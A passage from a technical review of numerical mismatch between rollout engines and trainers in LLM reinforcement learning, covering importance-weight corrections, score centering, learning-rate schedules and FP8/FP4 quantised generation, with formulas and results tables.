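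R3 cut the KL divergence between the programs from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense 8-billion-parameter model. Tokens with large mismatches became ten times rarer. Without R3, a GRPO run on the same kind of model collapsed at step 120. Ma and colleagues report that R3 prevented such collapses and did better than GSPO and capped importance weights.

The method makes a mixture-of-experts model only as stable as a dense one, and dense models can collapse too. It is also harder to apply in asynchronous systems that load new weights in the middle of a response, because an older router made some of the recorded choices.

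These are the reported costs of shrinking the disagreement:

| Repair | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | no loss of speed, but needs loss scaling |
| FP32 in the rollout engine only | generation nearly 3 times slower |
| FP32 in the trainer's RoPE path | 0.90% to 2.04% more trainer computation time |
| FP32 in all three places | 5.33% to 10.92% more, plus up to 0.89 GiB per GPU |
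| Replaying expert choices | 3.45% slower |

### Weighting each token by its ratio

Importance sampling leaves the mismatch in place and corrects the gradient for it. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for a sampled token and $q$ the rollout engine's, both computed with the weights that generated the response. Multiplying the token's gradient by $k = p/q$ makes the token count in proportion to how often the trainer would have sampled it.

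Yu and colleagues' formula for this ratio follows from the difference between the two programs' log-odds:

$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Rearranging gives the engine's odds *against* the token, and adding 1 to both sides gives $1/q$:

$$\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{\varepsilon} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{q} = 1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying by $p$ then gives

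$$k = \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 0.99 + 0.01 × 2.718 = 1.02 for a token with $p = 0.99$. For a token with $p = 0.1$, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.718 = 2.55.

Exact weights are right on average, but a few of them can be enormous. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, the average of $e^\varepsilon$ was 7.07, while the average of its square, the second moment, was 9.2 million. Very rare extreme values can produce such a gap. If one token in a million had a value of 3 million and all the others had 1, the average would be 4 and the second moment about 9 million. The gradient would then depend heavily on whether such a token was in the batch.

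The figure of 9.2 million somewhat overstates the problem, because the gradient's error depends on $(1-p)\,e^\varepsilon$, whose second moment was 22.9. Even so, the theoretical bound on the random error is more than twenty times as large as it would be without any correction.

### Capped and masked weights

Practical methods limit the weights, which introduces some bias. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues introduced for this mismatch, replaces $k$ with $\min(k, C)$. With a cap $C$ of 2, a token's weight of 2.55 becomes 2. IcePop, from the Ling Team, sets the weight to zero when $k$ lies outside a fixed interval. With an interval from 0.5 to 2, the same token would contribute nothing.

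Other methods multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response and cap or mask the product. Unlike separate token weights, this also corrects for the text that came before each token. But the product varies far more than the individual ratios, so learning is slower. Many implementations also need an extra pass through the trainer to compute $p$, which Qi and colleagues estimate accounts for about 25% of training.

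A fixed cap hits unlikely tokens hardest. A token with $p = 0.1$ reaches a cap of 2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.75, but a token with $p = 0.99$ doesn't reach it until $\varepsilon$ is 4.6. Since Yu and colleagues found that $\varepsilon$ is spread about equally widely at every level of confidence, they argue that the limit should apply to $\varepsilon$ instead. Their calibrated importance sampling caps $e^\varepsilon$ at $1+\lambda$, which gives

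$$\min\big(k,\ 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is 1.19 for every token:

| Trainer's probability | Ratio when ε = 1 | Weight with a fixed cap of 2 | Calibrated cap | Calibrated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 2.55 | 2 | 3.07 | 2.55 |

For nearly certain tokens, the calibrated cap gets so close to 1 that it would cut off rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. The method therefore keeps the factor $1-p$ in the cap at or above 0.005. Small weights need no limit because $k$ can't fall below $p$. Tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

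Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems and tested them on five sets of maths problems. These are the average scores over three random seeds:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
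| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated cap scored highest on every model, but it led IcePop by less than one point, and the standard deviation between seeds was often more than half a point. Exact weights did better than the theory suggests, scoring higher than training without correction on two of the three models. The harm from a huge second moment may appear only in longer runs.

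The details of a method matter more than the choice among good methods. With the smallest model, removing the lower limit of 0.005 cut the average score from 34.8 to 29.0. The score fell to 8.9 with a fixed cap of 1.13, which changes about as many tokens as the calibrated cap, and to 6.0 when the smallest weights were also raised.

### Which corrections track the matched run

Comparing accuracy can't show whether a correction repairs the mismatch or helps in some other way. Zhong and colleagues could check this because they had VeXact, which removes the mismatch completely. They added corrections to an ordinary vLLM run with Qwen3 1.7B and looked for the one whose reward curve stayed closest to VeXact's.

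The best combination capped each token's weight and also dropped every response whose accumulated mismatch was too large. The cap works because it restores the probability that recomputation leaves out. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the trainer's current probability,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{p} \times \frac{p}{q} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{q}$$

The product has the engine's probability in the denominator, as it should, unless the cap intervenes.

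Dropping responses based on the correction ratio $p/q$ worked better than dropping them based on $\pi_\theta/q$. The second ratio also grows when the policy learns something, so a threshold on it can discard useful responses. Using $k_1$ or $k_3$ to add up the mismatch made little difference.

This is good evidence that reweighting can nearly remove the mismatch, at least for one small dense model on maths. But the thresholds came from earlier work, and a team without a matched engine has no good way to tune them. The published results also conflict. Training with capped token weights collapsed in Qi and colleagues' BF16 test, while in *Beyond Precision* capping was the only correction that prevented a collapse.

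### Smaller updates

In February 2026, *Beyond Precision* proposed that the mismatch is a problem of optimisation. Its main run trained Qwen3 4B on maths problems with a learning rate of 0.000001. At around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities for whole responses rose sharply. A learning rate ten times lower kept the gap small, whereas a gap caused by rounding alone should not depend on the size of the updates.

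This run was slower than the first and progressed unevenly, with a sudden surge at about step 1,500. The paper's hypothesis is that large, noisy updates eventually push the weights into a region where the model magnifies rounding differences. The mismatch then makes the gradient noisier, which makes the next updates worse.

A low learning rate from the start wastes time, so the proposed schedule lowers the rate only after a surge in response length, which serves as a warning sign. In these runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more at around step 100. The schedule multiplies the step number of the surge by 1.8 and uses the result as the interval between halvings of the learning rate, down to a tenth of its original value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the interval was 204 steps. With this schedule, both the 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model trained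 stably and reached higher peak accuracy.

A fixed schedule based on passes through the data would have been hard to set. With a quarter of the training problems, the collapse came slightly later than with all of them, whereas it would have come four times sooner if it depended only on the number of passes.

The link to response length has some theoretical support, since the paper proves that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the length. Tripling the length therefore raises this limit ninefold. However, the main published measure adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses can raise it even if the error per token stays the same. A lower learning rate would delay many kinds of collapse, so the schedule's success doesn't show that the mismatch was the cause.

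### Subtracting the drift

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the instability to drift, the part of the update that pulls the trainer towards the engine's probabilities whenever a response is going well. The engine gets the trainer's new weights after each step, so the trainer keeps moving towards a distorted copy of itself and the error compounds. If the engine's model were fixed, the imitation would be harmless because it would eventually stop.

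They tested this by disturbing the engine's weights while training Qwen3 1.7B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with rewards centred on the group average. This fits the explanation, since drift is proportional to the average reward and centring reduces that average.

Score centering removes the drift by subtraction. Write $s_v$ for the gradient of token $v$'s log-probability in the trainer, which statisticians call the score, and $q_v$ for the engine's probability of that token. The method replaces the sampled token's score $s$ by

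$$\tilde{s} = s - \sum_v q_v\, s_v$$

In the earlier example, the trainer gave two equally good tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, while the engine gave A 0.52. Their scores of 0.5 and −0.5 averaged 0.02 under the engine's probabilities, and subtracting that average gives centred scores of 0.48 and −0.52. Over the engine's samples, the centred scores average 0.52 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0, so the mismatch no longer makes training favour A.

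The subtracted term doesn't depend on which token the engine sampled, so sampling a rare token can't make it very large. Computing the term exactly would require the engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary. In practice, the engine returns probabilities for only its 128 most likely tokens, and the trainer's probabilities fill in the rest. Using just 32 tokens worked as well as using the full list.

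Qwen3-30B-A3B trained stably for 800 steps without any correction when the rollout engine used mildly compressed numbers. As the compression became more severe, the advantage of score centering over capped weights grew.

An accurate critic should have much the same effect. If it predicts the expected reward at every token, the average advantage at each token is zero, so the drift is too. PPO with a good critic may therefore tolerate the mismatch better than GRPO, although none of these experiments tests this. The difference would matter for RLHF with a learned reward model.

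### A constant error and a growing one

Whether the mismatch stays constant or grows depends partly on what it includes. Li, Zhou and Lan split it exactly, by running the trainer once more with the weights that the engine used:

$$\underbrace{\log p_\theta - \log q}_{\text{total mismatch}} = \underbrace{\big(\log p_\theta - \log p_{\text{old}}\big)}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\big(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q\big)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

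Here $p_\theta$ is the trainer's probability with its current weights, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's probability with the engine's older weights, and $q$ is the engine's own probability. If $p_\theta = 0.50$, $p_{\text{old}} = 0.40$ and $q = 0.42$, the lag is 0.22, the discrepancy is −0.05 and the total is 0.17.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown for 40 steps. One engine stored its weights in 8 bits, which causes much larger rounding errors than BF16. Its numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token. Another engine used BF16 but kept its original weights for the whole run, an extreme case of the staleness that asynchronous systems allow for speed. Its numerical discrepancy was below 0.001 per token, but its lag grew about a hundredfold.

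This seems to contradict *Beyond Precision*, which compared the two programs at the same weights and still found that the mismatch rose. Both results can be right, because the sharp rise there came at around step 300, long after these runs had ended. The Countdown responses were also limited to 377 tokens, which prevented the surge in length. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before every collapse in their longer runs, which supports the view that it doesn't stay constant forever. Either way, the learning rate affects the lag, because the lag comes entirely from the trainer's own updates. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that staleness is more harmful at a higher learning rate.

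The two kinds of error respond to different corrections. These are the 0.6-billion-parameter model's test scores after 40 steps. It scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% with no mismatch beyond ordinary BF16 rounding:

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Stale engine | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Capped weights | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
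| Capped weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | not run | 31.7% | 30.3% |

Score centering completely repaired the damage from the 8-bit engine but did poorly with stale weights. It removes the drift and keeps the useful part of the update, but that part still reflects what the old policy would sample. This leftover error stays small when the discrepancy is constant, but with stale weights it makes the next update worse, which increases the lag. Weighting by the ratio interrupts this cycle only while the ratios stay close together. With the larger model, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, and capped weights started to fail at the same step.

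The discrepancy-lag correction treats the two errors separately. For each token, the update is the advantage times

$$m\,\rho\, s - \sum_v q_v\, m_v\, \rho_v\, s_v, \qquad \rho = \frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

The ratio $\rho$ corrects for the lag, and $m$ is 0 for tokens that PPO's clipping would exclude and 1 for the rest. The sum is the engine's average of the same expression, so subtracting it removes the drift caused by the numerical discrepancy, as in score centering. When the effective sample size of $\rho$ falls below one half, the trainer also sends its current weights to the engine.

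With the 1.7-billion-parameter model and a stale engine, this correction reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for training without staleness. Capped weights reached 0.5%, or 36.6% when the engine also received new model weights at the same threshold. The new correction also needed these updates, since two of three runs without them ended below their starting accuracy. The KL divergence measured on the engine's responses didn't reveal these failures, because the policy had changed on text that the old policy never generated.

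On the smaller model, combining capped weights with centering worked as well as the new method and needs no extra pass through the trainer. The tests were also much smaller and simpler than a real run. They used 64 test problems from a simple number game and mostly tiny models, although a check with Qwen3 8B also favoured the methods that weight the lag over centering alone. Zhong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts run improved for 280 steps before the mismatch ruined it, so a correction that works for 40 steps may still fail later. Recording the lag and the numerical discrepancy separately over several hundred steps with long responses would show whether the discrepancy eventually grows too.

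## Generating and training in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Teams use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers to speed up generation, even though rounding to 16 bits can already ruin a run. Generation took about 70% of the training time in a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, according to Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025). Memory speed limits generation, and smaller numbers are faster to read. DeepSeek-V4 already generates its rollouts in FP4, as Zhou, Shao and colleagues note in *AIS* (2026). The main experiments all trained on problems with automatically checked answers.

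### Scale, round and restore

Quantisation means storing or computing with numbers of fewer bits. FP8 and FP4 have few values to choose from, so the program first divides the numbers by a scale that makes the largest one fit:

$$S = \frac{\max |X|}{F_{\max}}, \qquad \hat{X} = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{S}\right), \qquad \tilde{X} = S\,\hat{X}$$

Here $X$ is a list of numbers, and $F_{\max}$ is the format's largest value, 448 for FP8 (E4M3) and 6 for FP4. Each number is rounded to the nearest value in the format. Multiplying the rounded values by the scale $S$ gives $\tilde{X}$, the approximation the model uses.

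The table shows this for four numbers. The scale is 1.2/448 = 0.00268 in FP8 and 1.2/6 = 0.2 in FP4. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

| Original | FP8, scaled | FP8, rounded | FP8, restored | FP4, scaled | FP4, rounded | FP4, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 448 | 448 | 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| −0.52 | −194.1 | −192 | −0.514 | −2.6 | −3 | −0.6 |
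| 0.13 | 48.5 | 48 | 0.129 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 14.9 | 15 | 0.040 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

One large number can reduce the precision of all the others that share its scale. If the first number were 24, the FP4 scale would be 4 and the other three would all round to zero. Programs therefore often give each small block of numbers its own scale. Tensorwise scaling uses one scale for a whole matrix, rowwise scaling uses one for each row, and blockwise scaling uses one for each block of, say, 128 by 128 numbers. NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits.

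### Weights, activations and the KV cache

Quantising the weights to 8 bits halves the memory they take and the data the GPU reads for each token. It doesn't speed up the arithmetic by itself, because a GPU's fast 8-bit multiplication needs both inputs in 8 bits. To use it, the program also has to quantise the activations on every forward pass, because they change with the text.

Quantising the KV cache lets the GPU work on more responses at once. With Qwen3 8B, the cache for a 20,000-token response takes about 2.9 GB in 16 bits and 1.5 GB in 8 bits.

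In the simplest set-up, only the rollout engine uses low precision and the trainer stays in BF16. A fully quantised run also does the trainer's forward and backward passes in FP8, but it still needs more precise master weights. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring FP8 values are typically 0.001 to 0.003 apart, over a thousand times the size of a typical update, so one update changes the FP8 value of only about one in every one to two thousand weights. *QuRL* (2026) treats this as a problem for generation as well, because the engine's quantised weights barely reflect the latest update. It rescales the weights so that updates are larger relative to the rounding.

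### 8-bit generation with a 16-bit trainer

FlashRL, by Liu and colleagues, was an early open-source attempt. It changes vLLM so it can quantise new weights to FP8 or 8-bit integers after every update, and it corrects the gradient with capped importance weights. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, built at Nvidia, that also quantises the KV cache. Adaptive importance sampling (AIS), by Zhou and colleagues, changes the strength of the gradient correction from batch to batch.

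| System | Models | Faster generation | Accuracy with correction | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashRL | Qwen2.5 32B | about 30% | level with BF16 | marked drop |
| FP8-RL | Qwen3 8B | 10–20%, or 44% with the KV cache | close to BF16 | noticeable drop |
| FP8-RL | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30–50% | close to BF16 in one test, crash in another | not tested |
| AIS | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B | 13–28% (Qwen3 8B) | above BF16 on 8 of 12 tests | up to 12 points lower |

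The 30% figure for FlashRL comes from *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). If generation takes 70% of a step, a 30% gain in generation speed shortens the whole step by only 16%. *QuRL* reports 20% to 80% more throughput on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and verl's documentation gives over 35%.

In Qiu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3 8B, quantising the KV cache alone sped up generation by 38%, almost twice the gain from quantising the weights and activations. Responses ran to 20,000 tokens, and the BF16 engine kept running out of cache space and interrupting them. With short responses, the gain would probably be much smaller. The system has to recalibrate the cache's scales at every step because the policy keeps changing.

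Some layers are best kept in higher precision. Qiu and colleagues did this for the output layer because errors there directly affect the token probabilities. In the mixture-of-experts model, quantising the router raised the KL divergence between the two programs. Keeping the router in BF16 avoided this increase, and using FP32 instead gave little further benefit.

AIS starts from a capped ratio $\min(\rho, C)$, where $\rho$ is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the engine's, and applies only part of it:

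$$w = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\min(\rho, C) - 1\big)$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ rises with the average gap between the two programs' log-probabilities until the gap reaches 0.02, and falls when a few large weights dominate the batch. For example, if the average gap is 0.01 and the effective sample size is 0.81, $\alpha$ is 0.5 × √0.81 = 0.45, and a token with a ratio of 1.6 gets a weight of 1.27. A further term lowers $\alpha$ when large weights coincide with large advantages.

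| Model and test | BF16 | FP8, no correction | FP8, capped weights | FP8, AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, school maths | 89.8 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 26.8 | 34.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, MATH-500 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, AIME 2025 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

The losses without correction are large, especially on harder problems, but the leads over BF16 are less convincing. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 6.6-point lead is two problems, and Zhou and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. They also capped responses at 1,024 tokens or fewer during training, so the mismatch had few tokens over which to accumulate.

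The main reported speed-up of 1.5 to 2.76 times comes from a diffusion language model, which reprocesses the whole sequence at every step and so gains more from fast arithmetic. The engine's copy of Qwen3 8B shrank from 14.9 to 7.45 GB, but peak memory in the diffusion runs rose by 1 to 3 GB because the trainer kept its own weights, gradients and optimiser state at higher precision.

### Putting the trainer in FP8 as well

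Qiu and colleagues' crash happened when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using FP8 generation, a BF16 trainer, and capped weights as the only correction. The KL divergence between the generation and training programs climbed slowly, then jumped above 5 around step 700, and accuracy fell at the same time. When the trainer also used FP8, the divergence stayed moderate and accuracy stayed close to that of the BF16 run. *Jet-RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Performance typically dropped by more than 5% with FP8 generation and a BF16 trainer, and by about 1% when both used FP8.

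Using FP8 in both the trainer and the generation engine doesn't guarantee that their numbers match, because each may choose its own scales. SkyRL, a training library, avoids this by sending the trainer's FP8 weights and scales directly to the engine. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *FP8 Reinforcement Learning in SkyRL* that this cut step time by up to 23% with convergence close to BF16, though they are describing their own product. On newer Nvidia GPUs, LMSYS (2026) uses extra memory to store a second FP8 copy, arranged for the backward pass, so that the trainer doesn't have to quantise numbers it has already rounded.

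The backward pass also needs more range. Qiu and colleagues found that training with E4M3 for everything worked for about 500 steps and then collapsed. Gradients in the expert layers varied too much in size for the format, and the worst blocks lost up to half of their gradient data. Switching the backward pass to E5M2, the FP8 format with the wider range, kept training stable for the full 600 steps.

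Qiu and colleagues got no significant speed-up from FP8 training, so its main benefit for them was the smaller mismatch. *Jet-RL*, however, reports training up to 1.41 times as fast.

### How FP8 noise lets garbled text spread

Chen and colleagues found that a fully quantised run can fail even when the generation and training programs agree fairly well. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, using capped weights and four updates per batch. Training was stable with FP8 generation and a BF16 trainer. When the trainer also used FP8, entropy surged after about 100 steps because a small but fast-growing share of responses was full of garbled text. Training should have suppressed these responses, since only 6.64% of them had a positive advantage.

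The problem starts in the importance ratio, which now divides one probability calculated in FP8 by another. This division made the relative error 1.7 to 2.9 times as large, while two independent errors of equal size would make it only 1.4 times as large. Unlikely tokens may account for the rest of the increase, because their errors hardly affect an average of probabilities but count fully in an average of ratios.

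Suppose a garbled token has a negative advantage. In BF16, its probability was 0.050 before the update and is 0.042 now, so the ratio is 0.84 and training keeps pushing the probability down. If FP8 gives 0.052 and 0.041 instead, the ratio is 0.79, which is below the clip bound of 0.8. The token then contributes no gradient, although neither probability was off by more than 4%.

Noise also moves some tokens' ratios back inside the bounds, but it pushes more of them out because most start well inside. Even with blockwise scaling, clipping removed nearly four times as many tokens as in BF16. Late in training, about 70% of the wrongly clipped tokens were at the lower bound, and nearly 90% of those came from the high-entropy responses. Training therefore failed to penalize the policy's worst text, and the policy produced more of it, which raised entropy further.

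Lowering the bound from 0.8 to 0.6 prevented the surge but let through too many downward pushes. Rewards and response lengths stayed below those of the BF16 run.

### Calibrated clipping

Chen and colleagues' remedy chooses the bounds by comparison with BF16. Let $F(r)$ be the share of tokens with negative advantages whose ratio is below $r$. The new lower bound is

$$L = F_{\text{FP8}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{BF16}}(0.8)\big)$$

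If 1% of these tokens have a BF16 ratio below 0.8, and 1% have an FP8 ratio below 0.66, the lower bound becomes 0.66. FP8 then clips the same share of tokens as BF16 would, though not necessarily the same ones. Next, the method moves the upper bound until the balance between upward and downward pushes matches that in BF16.

This takes two extra BF16 forward passes, but only every 20 steps, because the right bounds change slowly. By the usual count of operations, that adds about 3% to the computation in each update, on average.

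The table shows average scores on eight maths tests for the first two models, and AIME 2024 scores for a third model, which Chen and colleagues trained with DAPO:

| Generation and trainer | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 14B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, BF16 | 57.6 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| FP8, BF16 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| FP8, FP8 tensorwise | 46.1 | 49.1 | 35.7 |
| The same, calibrated | 55.9 | 51.1 | 47.9 |
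| FP8, FP8 blockwise | 54.1 | 50.8 | 41.6 |
| The same, calibrated | 58.6 | 53.4 | 47.4 |

Calibration recovers most of the loss in every setting. Blockwise FP8 even scored higher than BF16 in the GRPO runs, but this is probably chance. When Chen and colleagues recalibrated every 10, 20 or 40 steps, the scores were 58.3, 56.5 and 57.9, which suggests that differences of one or two points mean little. With DAPO, every FP8 run scored at least 3 points below BF16.

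The advertised training throughput of 1.5 times BF16 is for tensorwise scaling, whose accuracy stayed slightly below BF16's. Blockwise scaling matched BF16's accuracy with GRPO but was only 10% to 20% faster. Both speed figures come from a separate test that left out the BF16 passes.

Wrongly clipped tokens may not be the whole problem. CISPO, which Khatri and colleagues favoured, keeps a gradient for tokens that PPO would drop, so it shouldn't lose the penalty on garbled text. But it still collapsed after about 300 steps in the same FP8 set-up.

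Qiu and colleagues' results look like the opposite of these, since their BF16 trainer crashed and their FP8 trainer didn't. The models differ, and a mismatch between the two programs harms a mixture-of-experts model more. The number of updates per batch may matter too. Their earlier experiments used one update per batch, and if this one did as well, the ratio stayed close to 1 and clipping was unlikely to cause problems.

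### 4-bit weights and the claim that noise helps

*QeRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia and three universities, presents noise more favourably. It stores the policy's frozen weights in NVFP4, keeps activations in 16 bits and trains only a LoRA adapter. A 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 15.2 to 5.9 GB, and a 32-billion-parameter model fitted on a single 80 GB GPU. Training ran 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as with 16-bit LoRA, at least in the first 30 steps. An older 4-bit format, NF4, saved as much memory but made training slower than 16-bit LoRA because converting its numbers takes time.

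Quantisation errors flatten the policy's probabilities and so raise its entropy. *QeRL* argues that the policy then tries more alternatives and finds better answers. Because rounding errors stay fixed while the need for exploration changes, the method also adds random noise that shrinks during training:

$$\sigma(k) = \sigma_{\text{start}} \left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{end}}}{\sigma_{\text{start}}}\right)^{\frac{k-1}{K-1}}$$

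Here $\sigma(k)$ is the size of the noise in stage $k$ of $K$. If the noise falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 over ten stages, it shrinks by about 40% from each stage to the next. The program adds the noise to existing weights in the normalisation layers, so the noise takes no extra memory.

These are the average scores of Qwen2.5 models on four maths tests:

| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
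| 16-bit, all weights | 37.3 | 43.3 | 46.2 |
| 16-bit LoRA | 35.7 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| NVFP4 LoRA | 37.0 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| NVFP4 LoRA with added noise | 36.4 | 42.0 | 45.6 |

Quantisation alone changed the score by +1.3, +0.3 and −0.8 points compared with 16-bit LoRA, which is weak evidence of a benefit. The added noise had a larger effect at 14 and 32 billion parameters, but that noise doesn't depend on quantisation. Adding it to 16-bit LoRA would show whether the 4-bit weights contribute anything, but the main results don't include that run.

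Results with other 4-bit formats are evidence against the idea that rounding noise is useful in general. On school maths with the 7-billion-parameter model, 16-bit LoRA scored 88.1, NVFP4 88.5, MXFP4 (which has coarser scales) 86.4 and NF4 85.0. The gains seem to depend on the format, even though the higher entropy is supposed to come from quantisation itself.

There is better evidence that 4-bit weights do no harm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that NF4 with LoRA matched BF16 on five benchmarks at 32 billion parameters. That project couldn't test the exploration claim with NVFP4 because vLLM's software for the format needs Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. On an H100, the software expands the weights back to 16 bits. *QeRL* ran NVFP4 on H100s using different software.

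### 4-bit arithmetic on both inputs

*QeRL* still multiplies in 16 bits. Blackwell GPUs can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, up to twice as fast as 8-bit ones, but only if the activations are also in 4 bits. In *QUADS*, Zhuge, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 25-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token. They trained all its weights with GRPO on maths and coding problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. With a BF16 trainer and no alignment, the run collapsed after about 150 steps.

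To find the cause, they quantised the weights and the activations separately. Quantising either one widened the gap between the programs' log-probabilities, but the activations accounted for most of the increase. The gap with 4-bit activations alone was much closer to the gap with both quantised than to that with 4-bit weights alone.

Mismatches in the weights are also easier to fix. Both programs start from identical weights, so the two copies will agree if the trainer rounds its own in the same way. The trainer keeps BF16 master weights and computes the gradient as if the rounding hadn't happened. Matching the rounding doesn't work for activations, because the programs' activations differ slightly before rounding. If one program has 2.49 and the other 2.51, FP4 rounds them to 2 and 3, so a gap of 0.02 becomes 1. In the reported tests, rounding the activations on both sides increased the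 mismatch.

Zhuge and colleagues instead make the engine's activations more accurate by also quantising the rounding error and subtracting it. In the earlier example, FP4 turned the four numbers into 1.2, −0.6, 0.1 and 0, so the errors are 0, −0.08, −0.03 and −0.04. With a separate scale of 0.08/6 = 0.0133, FP4 stores these errors as 0, −0.08, −0.027 and −0.04. Subtracting them gives 1.2, −0.52, 0.127 and 0.04, almost the original numbers. To save time, the engine does this only for the half of the channels with the largest errors.

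| Set-up | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 73.15 |
| FP8 in both programs | 72.88 |
| FP4 generation, BF16 trainer | 51.37 |
| FP4 generation, aligned weights | 71.1 |
| FP4 generation, aligned weights and corrected activations | 72.86 |

Plain FP4 generation was about 1.3 times as fast as FP8, and the full method was about 16% faster. The gain is modest for the added complexity, and it has only been shown on one model for 260 steps, far fewer than Qiu and colleagues' FP8 run completed before it crashed.

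### When noise explores and when it destabilises

The experiments disagree less than their claims do, because the noise enters at different places:

| Experiment | What is in low precision | Do both programs round alike? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| QeRL | frozen weights | yes | about as good as 16-bit LoRA, sometimes better |
| AIS without correction | engine's weights and activations | no | large losses on hard problems |
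| QUADS without alignment | engine's weights and activations | no | collapse |
| Chen and colleagues, FP8 in both | weights and activations | only roughly | entropy surge |

In *QeRL*, the policy is the 4-bit model with its adapter. The trainer computes gradients using the same rounded weights that generated the responses, so the rounding changes the starting point without biasing the updates. The added noise is a partial exception because it changes between forward passes, but it shrinks a hundredfold during training. LoRA also leaves the rounded weights frozen, whereas Zhuge and colleagues had to quantise new weights after every update.

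Zhou and colleagues also claim an exploration benefit, even though their engine and trainer round differently. With FP8 generation, rewards on school maths rose faster at first but became unstable later. Full importance weighting works against such a benefit, because it gives a token less weight when the engine samples it more often than the trainer's policy would. The policy sees more examples of rare choices, but on average it gets no extra push towards them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the cause, and better regularisation could explain the same gains.

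A simple control would be a BF16 run with a higher sampling temperature, which directly flattens the policy's probabilities. If that run matched the quantised run's entropy and learned just as fast, there would be no reason to credit the rounding. Higher entropy also doesn't prove that exploration is useful, since Chen and colleagues' garbled responses had high entropy too.

Zhou and colleagues say they didn't test RLHF-style preference learning. Garbled text could do more damage there than in maths, because a learned reward model may give it a high score, and no change to the clip bounds would then suppress it.
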